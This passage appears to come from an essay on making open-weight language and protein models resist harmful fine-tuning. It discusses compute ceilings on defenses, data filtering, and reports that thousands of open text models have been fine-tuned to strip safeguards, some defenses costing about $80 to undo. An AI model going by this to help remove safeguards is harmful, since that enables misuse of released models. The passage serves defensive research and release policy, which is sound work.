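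Nobody would use more compute to break a defense than to train an equivalent model without it, so the compute needed for that training also sets a ceiling on how much a defense can require. By the 6ND rule, pre-training the 3-billion-parameter protein model took about 5.7e21 FLOP, which is below the visible level, so even if its defense were perfect, someone could train an equivalent model undetected. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the ceiling is 2.3e22 FLOP, barely above the visible level. The ceiling is well above that level only for large models, such as one with 70 billion parameters that took 6.3e24 FLOP to train. Starting from a different open-weight model that has no defense may take less compute than either option.

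### Whether the work is worth continuing

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so they set the more modest goal of making harmful fine-tuning sufficiently troublesome. They think each method is imperfect but that several together could reduce harm substantially. They also note that private companies have little incentive to pay for this research, since the results will only ever resist some attacks.

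The findings on filtering give this position some support. Filtering lasts much longer than any safeguard added afterwards, and it survives the accidental damage ordinary users do. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the resources needed to undo it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They also found that their models needed data from a viral family to perform well on that family, so controlling access to the data might protect a filtered model better than the filter alone, though this would help less where the data is already public. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works for whole scientific fields but not for simple tendencies such as toxicity, and it is unclear whether it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work.

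The case against relying on resistance for an open release seems stronger. An attacker only has to break a model once and can then share the result with everyone. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A defense that costs $80 to undo may stop a casual user from doing the work, but not from downloading a copy that somebody else has altered. To prevent this, a defense would have to defeat the most capable person who wants to break it, for as long as copies exist, while training methods improve and chips get cheaper.

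Özcan and colleagues therefore propose that how openly a model is released should depend on how safe it has been shown to be, with open release only if there is credible evidence that the developer can control the risks. Tampering tests could supply some of that evidence, but results so far mostly support keeping the weights of a dangerous model closed.
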